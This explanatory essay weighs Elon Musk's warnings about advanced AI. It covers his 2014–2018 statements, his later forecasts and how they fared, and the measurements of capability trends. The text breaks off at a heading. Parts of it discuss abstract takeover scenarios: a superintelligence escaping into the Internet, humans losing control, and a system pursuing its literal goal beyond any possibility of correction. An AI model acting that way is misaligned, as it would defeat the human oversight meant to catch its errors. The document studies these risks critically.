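# Elon Musk's warnings about advanced AI, and whether closeness to the research is a reason to worry

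## What Musk said about AI between 2014 and 2018

Elon Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX throughout the 2010s. From 2014 he told audiences that artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy human civilisation. He was not an AI researcher, but he had put money into AI laboratories and knew some of the people who ran them, and he said that what he saw there frightened him. Many researchers, who saw more of the work than he did, thought he was wrong.

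Most people encountered these warnings secondhand. When the AI website Emerj tried to collect everything Musk had said on the subject up to April 2017, its editor found that most articles just repeated other reporting. This is a problem because some of the later disputes depend on single words.

Four terms come up often. Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as playing the board game Go or steering a car. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence, which Musk usually called "digital superintelligence", far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In 2018 Musk also predicted another world war and perhaps a new Dark Age, and he hoped that a settlement on Mars would help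 civilisation recover. Such a disaster would fall outside the definition if civilisation did recover.

### How Musk came to the subject

Musk later said that as a student he had counted AI among the few technologies likely to change humanity's future. He seems to have got the idea that AI might end that future from Demis Hassabis, who was building it. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, had co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to create AGI. He met Musk in 2012 at a conference that the investor Peter Thiel's fund had organised, and then visited him at the SpaceX factory near Los Angeles.

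Musk told Hassabis over lunch that he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness would survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and then put $5 million into DeepMind as a way to monitor it. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, report that Hassabis said Mars would work as a refuge only if the machines did not follow. Musk also describes the meeting in his *Complaint* (2024), which opened his lawsuit against the AI company OpenAI, and says that Hassabis raised the danger. The three accounts agree on that point, though presumably all of them come from the two men themselves.

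In June 2014, before his warnings had drawn much attention, Musk said on the television channel CNBC that he had also invested in a second AI company, Vicarious, to keep watch on AI. This is evidence that he didn't invent the motive later to make an ordinary investment look far-sighted.

He also argued about AI with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, at whose house he often stayed. Page thought that machines surpassing humans would simply be the next stage of evolution, and at one of Musk's birthday parties he called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone biased in favour of his own species. Isaacson places the party in 2013, and Metz and colleagues in July 2015. The later date is better supported because Metz and colleagues spoke to two of the guests. Musk's complaint also gives 2013, but its account of the quarrel follows Isaacson's nearly word for word, so it adds little independent evidence.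 Musk was still telling the story in April 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported from the courtroom in Oakland that he traced the whole origin of OpenAI to that insult.

At the end of 2013, Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves and spent an hour on a call urging Hassabis not to sell. They failed, and Google's purchase became public in January 2014. The sale ended Musk's stake. He later sat on an ethics board that DeepMind's founders had demanded as a condition of the deal, but it first met in August 2015 and, Isaacson reports, never met again. So when Musk began to warn the public in 2014, he was a former investor in the laboratory he talked about most. He was closer to the work in 2017, as a co-founder of OpenAI, which he left early in 2018.

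The other influence on Musk was *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford. The book is about what happens once machines surpass people in general intelligence, and whether they will save us or destroy us. Musk gave his first widely noticed warning after reading it, according to Newcomb's *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported, and joined the advisory board of CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge. So his alarm came partly from books that anyone could buy, as well as from private conversations and what he saw as an investor in a laboratory.

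### What AI could do in 2014

For decades, AI programs had beaten people only at single, tightly defined problems. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, could only play chess. By 2014, people were excited about deep learning. In this method, engineers show many examples to a large network of simple calculating units, and a training procedure adjusts the links between the units until the network's answers are right, so the engineers don't have to write rules for the task. Because they need to know little about the task itself, much the same method can turn speech into text, translate, or name the food in a photograph.

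In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto trained such a network to recognise common objects such as flowers, dogs and cars, and its accuracy surprised other scientists. Google won an auction to hire the three for $44 million. DeepMind, meanwhile, had built a system that learned to play old Atari video games such as Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

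These results were striking but very far from AGI. In 2014, no system could keep up a sensible conversation for long, write a substantial computer program, or be trusted with an errand that took several steps. No system could beat a top professional at Go either, and most researchers still thought that was about ten years away when DeepMind's program AlphaGo did it in 2016, as Metz and colleagues recount. People who followed the field disagreed even about how to describe DeepMind's work. In the discussion under *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a November 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, a reader with a technical background in AI called it narrow, while another replied that it was general in the range of problems its programs could learn. Both were partly right, because one learning method worked for many games, but each trained network played only the game it had practised. Musk's warnings were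 about where this research was heading, so nobody could check them by looking at the products of the day.

### The statements in order

Musk's earliest remarks were half-joking. In a CNBC interview on 17 June 2014, he brought up the *Terminator* films, spoke of "some scary outcomes", and answered "I don't know" when the hosts asked what anyone could do about them.

Musk's tone changed on the first weekend of August 2014. He recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", which he thought "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then loads the main software. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced both tweets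 in full and dated them 3 August. Scripps News's *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes* says he tweeted on Saturday, which was 2 August. The difference is probably due to time zones.

On 6 October, in a filmed conversation at a *Vanity Fair* conference, he said that machine intelligence was advancing faster than almost anyone realised, "even within Silicon Valley". He also imagined a superintelligence that is told to get rid of spam email and concludes that the best way is to get rid of humans.

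On 24 October 2014, Musk spoke at a symposium for the centenary of aeronautics teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the AI field and whether AI was anywhere near ready. Musk answered that, if he had to guess, AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and that he was coming round to the idea of national and perhaps international oversight. He then made the remark that drew headlines: "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but fails. When the questioner joked about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Musk replied that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison.

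MIT's video survives, and The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* places the answer one hour, seven minutes and twenty seconds in. Written versions differ slightly. The story ends "Doesn't work out" in The Daily Dot's transcript and "Didn't work out" in the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, but the meaning is the same. Shortened quotations have distorted the answer more, because leaving out the pentagram makes Musk seem to be calling AI evil. In the full answer, he faults the summoner, who is overconfident but means no harm.

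In mid-November 2014, a comment under Musk's name appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists debate, beneath Jaron Lanier's essay "The Myth of AI". It warned that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast the field was moving, and that something "seriously dangerous" might happen within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon vanished, and some readers suspected a hoax. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that Musk's spokespeople had confirmed he wrote it. He had meant it as a private email to Edge's founder, John Brockman. According to Bednar, Musk planned to write something longer for publication, but Emerj's catalogue, which runs to 2017, lists no such piece.

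The text therefore survives only in copies that readers made before the deletion, and the copies do not match. The one on LessWrong has "artificial intelligence" where SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has "artificial general intelligence". The SlashGear copy also includes a sentence, missing from the other, in which Musk calls himself "super pro technology". In both, Musk says he is not referring to narrow AI, so the meaning is the same. Still, this is the least reliable text in the record, and it is the only one of the main statements that gives a deadline.

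Over the next two years he spoke more calmly. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with such risks, announced that he had given it $10 million for AI safety research. At the Boao Forum in China that March he compared AI with nuclear physics, where it is easy to release energy but hard to contain it safely, and said, "I'm not against the advancement of AI." In February 2017 he told officials in Dubai to make sure that researchers "don't get carried away".

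On 15 July 2017, Musk spoke to the United States' National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk said that robots would do everything better than people, but that AI posed a worse danger than job losses because it was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He wanted rules in place before anything went wrong. GeekWire noted that a C-SPAN recording is on YouTube, which is worth checking because written versions differ on how Musk described his basis for speaking about AI. e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, has "exposure to the most cutting edge AI", while Morris (2017), *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, has "access to the very most cutting edge AI". "Access" suggests that he could see the research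 whenever he liked, whereas "exposure" could mean only that he had watched a demonstration.

Musk made the last of his main statements on 11 March 2018, when Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the television series *Westworld*, interviewed him on stage at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas. The quotations here come from two written accounts. *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*, by Syrmopoulos, quotes him as saying he is "very close" to the cutting edge, while *Our Last Innovation?*, the festival's own account by Preliasco (2018), has "really quite close". In both, he adds, "it scares the hell out of me." He pointed to AlphaGo and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level in about 70 hours by playing against itself.

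By then Musk had stopped hedging. He had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in 2014, but now he called it "far more dangerous than nukes", and he had told the governors as fact what he had called a "guess" at MIT. AlphaGo may explain part of the change, because it succeeded sooner than expected, though it plays only one game.

### Where Musk placed the danger

In early 2018, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that if Musk took the threat of AI seriously, he would stop building self-driving cars. Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February that Pinker had confused "functional/narrow AI" with general AI, which would have vastly more computing power and "an open-ended utility function" (Morris, 2018). A utility function is a score that a system acts to make as high as possible. Musk meant that a self-driving car's goals are limited to driving, whereas a general system might pursue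 its goal by any means and without limit.

Two weeks later, at SXSW, he said explicitly that "Narrow AI is not a species-level risk." He said it would eliminate jobs and produce better weapons, but that only digital superintelligence threatened the species. The second August tweet and the spam example had already identified superintelligence as the danger, and the Edge comment had excluded narrow AI from his warning.

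Elsewhere he was less careful to say which kind of AI he meant. The MIT answer and the governors' speech refer simply to "AI", and in the speech, given in Providence, he moved within minutes from the end of civilisation to the share of jobs in transport. Anyone who heard only that speech could fairly have concluded that he feared all AI. He also switched between warning about general AI, as in his reply to Pinker, and warning about superintelligence, as at SXSW. He could do so because he expected little delay between the two. At Boao he had suggested that a machine that reached human level would improve itself far beyond that level almost at once, an idea that people in the field call a "hard take-off". Many AI researchers doubted it. If they are right, general AI and superintelligence are separate events, perhaps with years between them in which to notice trouble, and a warning about superintelligence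 does not automatically apply to general AI.

### Four claims that need separate answers

Musk's warnings contain at least four claims, and each could be true while the others are false. Listeners tended to accept or reject the warnings as a whole.

One of Musk's claims was that AI is advancing very fast and that people outside the leading laboratories cannot see this. He said so at the *Vanity Fair* conference, in the Edge comment and again at SXSW. It is a factual claim, and in the Edge comment he attached dates to it.

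The claim about accidents does not depend on those dates. The spam filter and the overconfident summoner illustrate how people with decent intentions could cause a disaster, even if AGI is a century away.

When Musk told the governors about his exposure to cutting-edge AI, he was implying that people close to the research have evidence others lack, so others should heed their fears. That is hard to reconcile with his remark at SXSW that AI experts "think they're smarter than they are" and so discount the idea of a machine smarter than themselves. Most of those experts were closer to the research than he was, so if closeness is a reason for trust, he needs to explain why theirs should not count.

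Finally, Musk held that governments usually regulate after a run of accidents, and that with AI this would be too late. His argument depends on the danger being large and hard to reverse, but not on it being near or on Musk being especially well placed to judge it. The danger alone does not show that regulation would work, since a government agency might be unable to tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

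## The claim that outsiders underestimate the pace of AI

Musk made this claim most strongly in the deleted Edge comment of November 2014. He wrote that progress was "incredibly fast" and growing "at a pace close to exponential", and that outsiders had "no idea" of this. In the same comment he gave his deadline of five years, or "10 years at most", and said he was not crying wolf about something he didn't understand.

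Musk made claims about how fast AI is progressing and who can see that progress, and he forecast a date. Each could be right while the others are wrong. For example, progress could be very fast and still happen in the open. Even someone who knew the speed of progress and who could see it couldn't predict a date without also knowing how far there is to go.

Musk's claim about the rate is hard to check because he did not name the quantity that was growing. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as in 2, 4, 8, 16. In the discussion under *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one reader asked what anyone could be measuring, and others suggested papers, patents, the number of researchers, or the speed-up that new methods gave on a task. Some of these could have doubled every year while the programs themselves improved slowly. Musk may also have meant only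 "very fast", as many people do when they say "exponential".

DeepMind published a good deal in 2014 that outsiders could read. When a reader in that discussion asked what was going on there, another pointed to its Neural Turing Machines, networks that can write to and read from a separate memory, and to its work on deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the Atari results. In a January 2015 essay for Edge, DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, called it a wonderful time to work in AI, but wrote that "many difficult technical issues remain to be solved". The passage appears in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong. The founders had a reason to sound calm, since they had a company to protect, but they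 also had more exposure to DeepMind than Musk did, and they did not describe a five-year timeline.

### AlphaGo as evidence

Musk's main evidence, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, came after the comment. Go is harder for computers than chess because each turn offers too many moves for a program to search through as Deep Blue did. AlphaGo limited its search with two networks, one that suggested promising moves and another that estimated who was winning.

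In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won 5–0. DeepMind kept the result secret until late January 2016. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from the rules and from games against itself. It won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

The best support for Musk's claim about visibility is a remark by Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, where a team was building its own Go program. Two weeks before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, LeCun doubted that a machine able to beat a top player existed. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui about three months before his remark. The episode goes further than Musk's claim, because it shows that even the head of a rival laboratory could be wrong about what DeepMind had already done. But it falls well short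 of showing that the public has "no idea" how fast a whole field is moving, since the secret concerned one result and lasted less than four months, until DeepMind published its methods.

AlphaGo is weaker evidence about the rate. It arrived about ten years before most researchers expected, but people remember that forecast because it was strikingly wrong. Other forecasts about AI have been too optimistic, including Musk's own about driverless cars. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the claims made for deep learning, calls these "ridiculously overoptimistic" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). To find out whether experts underestimate the pace, someone would have to collect forecasts made in advance and count the misses in both directions.

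The 100–0 score also shows little more than that AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than its predecessor, since a player who wins 97 percent of games will win a hundred in a row about one time in twenty. Go suits this kind of training unusually well because the rules never change, a computer can play millions of games against itself, and every game ends with a clear winner. Running a company or doing research has none of these features.

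### Why speed does not give a date

Musk's comment appeared beneath *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already made the main objection to Musk's dates. Lanier was discussing people who argue that because our understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, we will understand all of it soon. He thought this was absurd "if you don't know the basic geography which you're traversing". We don't know what the goal is or how far away it is, so we can't predict when we will reach it, even though we are accelerating.

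The same objection applies to AI, and a little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose that the abilities of AI systems double every year, and that a dangerous system needs *G* times the ability of today's best. The wait is then the number of doublings in *G*, or log₂ *G* years:

- If the gap is tenfold, it takes about 3.3 years.
- If the gap is a thousandfold, it takes about 10 years.
- If the gap is a millionfold, it takes about 20 years.

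All of these fit "a pace close to exponential". At one doubling a year, Musk's five years imply a 32-fold gap, and his ten years imply a gap of about 1,000-fold. He gave no reason to think the gap was that small.

A good reply to Lanier is that, when growth is exponential, a large mistake about distance causes only a small mistake about time. In the example, someone who underestimates the gap by a factor of a thousand is wrong by only ten years. If progress were steady, with the same amount added each year, the same mistake would turn a wait of ten years into one of ten thousand. So a person who accepts that progress is and will stay exponential can't comfortably put the danger centuries away. Lanier's objection defeats attempts to predict a precise date, but it doesn't show that there is plenty of time.

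Much then depends on whether the growth continues. Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, argued in his own Edge essay that it usually doesn't. New technologies start out growing exponentially, but nobody pays attention while the numbers are small. Then the growth seems to explode, people make extreme claims and warnings, and at about that time the curve usually hits limits and flattens. He thought AI was going through this in 2015. His account partly supports Musk, because he agreed that progress can look like a sudden jump "to someone who hasn't been following". But unlike Musk, he thought insiders would see an old trend continuing rather than a reason for alarm.

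MIRI shared Musk's fear of advanced AI but rejected his dates. It explained its position in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, a reply to several commenters on Lanier's essay. One of them, the physicist Lee Smolin, had complained that the people worried about AI seemed to have no argument except Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of components on a computer chip. MIRI answered that this was not its argument and that it did not think AI progress was exponential. It said that some kinds of hardware and software had improved exponentially and others had not, and that most areas of AI had no good measure of performance from which to plot a trend.

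MIRI also denied that human-level AI was likely within about twenty years. The post's author and Nick Bostrom both expected it later than the leading AI scientists in a survey did. They still wanted people to start work on safety, because they thought the problem was harder than managing climate change and would take several decades of preparation, and only a handful of people were working on it.

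Musk could have got the idea that advanced AI is dangerous from Bostrom's book, one of his main sources, but not his five-year timeframe. One LessWrong reader guessed, plausibly, that Musk had been talking to Legg, who expected AGI sooner than most people did.

Readers in the same discussion recalled that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had once guessed that machines would transform the world between 2008 and 2015. Another participant, who was building an AI system himself, expected machines to outperform people on a wide range of tasks by 2018, but called the talk of danger "pseudo-scientific". Other people in 2014 were afraid of AGI even though they expected it to take a long time, so when someone expects AGI doesn't tell us whether they think it is dangerous.

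### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, thought that people like Musk were misreading the results themselves. In his 2015 Edge essay, "Mistaking Performance for Competence", he argued that when we see a program perform well, we credit it with the competence a person would need to do the same. His example was a program that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. He agreed that this was impressive, and much better than researchers five years earlier would have predicted. But when a person labels a photograph like that, we can safely assume they also know what babies are, that babies are alive and toys are not, and that one shouldn't pick a baby up by the leg, and we can't assume any of this about the program.

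Brooks wrote a year before AlphaGo's results became public, but they fit his point well. A person who could beat Lee Sedol at Go could also learn a new board game from a page of rules or explain a move to a beginner, but AlphaGo could do neither. Its victory was good evidence that computers would soon be better than people at similar games, but it gave little reason to think they would soon be better at everything. Brooks compared this sort of inference to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives are just around the corner.

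His own conclusion went further than his argument supported. He wrote that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded", but also that researchers had no idea how hard the remaining problems were or how long they would take. If that's true, nobody was entitled to say that the danger was far away either. His history of the field supports this. It took thirty years to get from backpropagation, the training procedure for neural networks, to deep learning, and during that time many researchers were wrongly sure that backpropagation had no future.

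The gap between performance and competence has narrowed since then but has not closed. The best models of 2026 write, program and do mathematics, so Brooks's contrast between one skill and general ability no longer applies to them. But tests can still overstate their competence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's overall index of ability.

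### How the 2014 forecast turned out

Musk's five years ended in November 2019 and his ten years in November 2024. He wrote "10 years at most", so it seems fair to judge the forecast by that deadline, although he literally predicted only a *risk* of something dangerous. Read literally, the forecast could never fail, because a risk can exist without anything happening. Whether it came true by the deadline depends on what "something seriously dangerous" means.

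It could mean a superintelligence that people can't control. This reading fits the text best, because Musk had set narrow AI aside and went on to write about companies that hoped to stop bad superintelligences from "escaping into the Internet". On this reading, he was wrong at both dates. In 2019 there was nothing close to a general AI system. By 2024 chatbots could write essays and computer programs, but no superintelligence existed.

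It could also mean a smaller disaster caused by AI that isn't narrow. The LessWrong post pointed out that a disaster could fall well short of ending the world and still be much worse than the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices fall and recover within minutes. Musk was wrong on this reading too. No AI suited to causing such a disaster existed in 2019. By 2024 a great many people were using AI that arguably was, but it had not caused a disaster on even the scale of the flash crash.

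Finally, it could mean any serious harm in which AI played a part. One LessWrong reader was willing to count the loss of a tenth of all jobs, or a flood of new drugs designed with the help of narrow AI. If we allow such a broad range of harms, and accept smaller ones, then Musk was right by 2019. But by that standard, his forecast had come true before he made it. MIRI's reply to the Edge debate mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that its own algorithms nearly bankrupted in 2012, faster than any person could react. We learn nothing from such a forecast, and Musk had said that he was not talking about narrow AI.

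The forecast therefore failed on both readings worth discussing. This counts against Musk's ability to predict when things will happen, and somewhat against the idea that his access to DeepMind had shown him how near the danger was. It is only weak evidence against his view of how fast AI was advancing because, if Lanier was right, someone could be correct about the speed and still be badly wrong about the date.

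### The later forecasts

Musk went on making forecasts, most of them about when AI would overtake people. The table gives eight of them.

| What Musk forecast | When he said it | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (he would "be surprised" if it had not arrived) | Before November 2024 | 2029 | Open |
| AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| More "sentient compute" in AI than in all humans | April 2024 | 2029 | Open, but unclear |
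| AI beyond the sum of human intelligence | July 2026 | About 2031 | Open |
| Humans probably no longer in control | July 2026 | About 2036 | Open |
| AI superhuman at anything digital | August 2026 | End of 2027 | Open |
| AI better than humans in all fields | September 2026 | End of 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| Superintelligence "has arrived" | November 2026 | Already met | Wrong on the usual definition |

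Only the first April 2024 forecast in the table has passed its deadline. Musk made it in a live conversation on X, and Marcus quotes it at length in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk said that the computing hardware devoted to AI was growing tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months, and that there were also many software breakthroughs. His "guess" was that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. He hedged twice, which he had not done in 2014, but he was still wrong. If the best models of November 2026 could not meet the standard of a good employee at one research group, the weaker models of 2025 were not smarter than any one human.

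Musk's reasoning had the gap that Lanier described. Even if hardware was growing tenfold a year, he did not say how much of it an AI system would need to be smarter than any human, or why that much would be available by the end of 2025.

Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that the forecast would fail, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not respond, either then or when Marcus offered another $1 million against the forecast of August 2026. His silence is weak evidence that he didn't believe what he was saying. A LessWrong reader had pointed out in 2014 that an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to Musk, so a bet can't show much about his sincerity. Someone who bets on doom and wins may also be unable to spend the money. To get around this, the reader proposed giving Musk $100 at once and having him pay back some gigantic sum if there was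 no AGI in ten years, a bet Musk would have lost in 2024.

Marcus's main complaint is that Musk keeps making the same forecast and quietly moving the date. He has a point. In April 2024 Musk thought AI would overtake any single person in about twenty months. In August 2026, more than two years later, he thought it would be superhuman at everything digital in about sixteen months. His other deadline moved similarly: in 2024 he expected AI to surpass all humans combined in 2029, and in July 2026 he expected it in about 2031. A forecaster who always says an event is a year and a half away will eventually be right, but his forecasts won't help anyone prepare.

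The forecast that AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level is easier to test than the vaguer "smarter than any one human", because one digital task at which humans still win would refute it. There were already candidates in September 2026, when Marcus noted that AI systems still made things up, didn't write prize-winning novels, and had solved "approximately zero" of ten challenges he had set at the end of 2024. He wrote that before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the forecast has another year to come true.

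According to the forum post *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he expected AI to exceed the *sum* of human intelligence in about five years. He also doubted that humans would still be in control in ten years, and compared the coming gap between AI and people to the gap between people and chimpanzees. The headline *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) leaves out "the sum of", which makes it sound as if he had postponed to 2031 what he once expected by 2025. His September forecast covered a wider range of abilities but gave a less definite date. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that he expected AI to outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028.

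On 22 November 2026, Musk announced on X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." The singularity is the point after which AI improves so quickly that people can no longer foresee what will happen. The evidence for this announcement is weak. It consists of a forum post, srmanuel's *Welcome to the Singularity* (2026), and a blog, Mark's *Elon Musk* (2026), though the wording is the same in both. According to srmanuel, Musk also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" that day about a claimed improvement in the safety of Tesla's self-driving software. This is odd, because in 2018 he had told Steven Pinker that self-driving cars were narrow AI and not what worried him.

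The announcement is also hard to reconcile with Musk's forecast of twelve weeks earlier, unless he thought AI had reached the predicted level a year early. By the usual definition, Hong's results show that the models on sale in November were not superintelligent, but they don't rule out a better system inside a laboratory. Musk gave no evidence of such a system, though his use of the word "unequivocal" called for it.

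### What the measurements show

In 2014 MIRI said there was nothing to draw a curve through. By 2026 there were several measures of overall progress, and at least one supports Musk's description of the pace as "close to exponential".

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* explains that this exponential growth was faster for models released in 2024 and 2025, with the length doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

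To give a date using this measure, Musk would have needed a threshold for danger and a doubling time. Suppose that a system becomes dangerous when it can do a task that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, and that today's best systems can do one-hour tasks. Closing that gap would take about eleven doublings, which is a little over six years at seven months each, or about three years at three and a half months each. But nobody knows whether a year-long task is the right threshold, since a system might be able to do one without being dangerous, or be dangerous without being able to do one.

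Progress looks less dramatic on other measures. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 and its later model o3 scored 149. The top score had reached 166 by the time of Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the best score rose in a roughly straight line until mid-to-late 2024, then in another straight line about twice as steep.

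The change came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them with a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the right result. nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and that each did so only once. If so, each company may have gained a single boost from the new method rather than progress that keeps feeding on itself. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed a similar speed-up. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools, showed none, perhaps because developers had not trained their models for those conditions.

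The most striking figures came out in November 2026. Before developers turn a model into a chatbot, they train it to predict text, and they call its average error the pretraining loss. This error can be expressed as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for what comes next. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to the results. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent.

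Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes this as further evidence that progress is accelerating. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects OpenAI catching up, and we shouldn't expect it to continue. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that OpenAI's loss had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

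A model's loss is also not the same as its ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, even though o3 scored 22 points higher on Epoch's index. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss departed from its old trend but Epoch's index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which pretraining loss doesn't capture.

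These figures also bear on Musk's claim that outsiders cannot see the pace of AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), says that labs rarely share this kind of data and publishes Anthropic's own curve in response. OpenAI's trend changed in February and the public learned of it in November, about nine months later, a longer wait than for AlphaGo. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model that is further ahead than anything outsiders can test. However, gw points out that most of the jump matches what people already knew from public remarks by OpenAI's president and from industry reporting. Outsiders in 2026 were some months behind and missed some of the detail, but they had an idea of how fast the field was moving.

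## The claim that well-meaning developers could cause a disaster by accident

In *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, Vance recounts a dinner at which Musk said he was afraid that Larry Page might be building a fleet of AI robots that could destroy mankind. Page was a close friend and a decent person, but this didn't comfort Musk. He thought Page "could produce something evil by accident" because Page's good nature led him to assume that machines would always do what people wanted.

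Musk's description of Page to Vance seems at odds with the account of the birthday party where Page called Musk a "specieist". In that account, Page could accept machines overtaking people as the next stage of evolution, so he would hardly call it an accident. The argument about accidents concerns developers who expect people to stay in charge, as Page does in Musk's description to Vance.

Musk also worried about a separate problem, that a few people would control AI. pbokelly (2017), in *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*, excerpts a *Vanity Fair* article that describes his answer, which was to get to very advanced AI first and share it with the world rather than leave it to an elite, even one made up of his friends. Sharing would spread the power, but it wouldn't prevent an accident. It might make one more likely, since more people could cause one.

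Put as premises, the argument about accidents is:

- A capable AI system pursues the goal that its designers actually gave it, whatever they had in mind.
- Designers leave things they care about out of the goal.
- If the system is strong enough, people can't correct it before it does terrible harm.
- Good intentions don't fix any of this.

The argument depends most on the premise about correction. Without it, the other premises describe ordinary software bugs, which people find and fix every day. The premise about intentions is too strong as stated, because a well-meaning developer is more likely to test a system carefully and to stop when something looks wrong. But Musk needs only the weaker claim that good intentions are not enough, which he illustrated in his MIT answer with the man with the pentagram.

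### The spam filter and the strawberry picker

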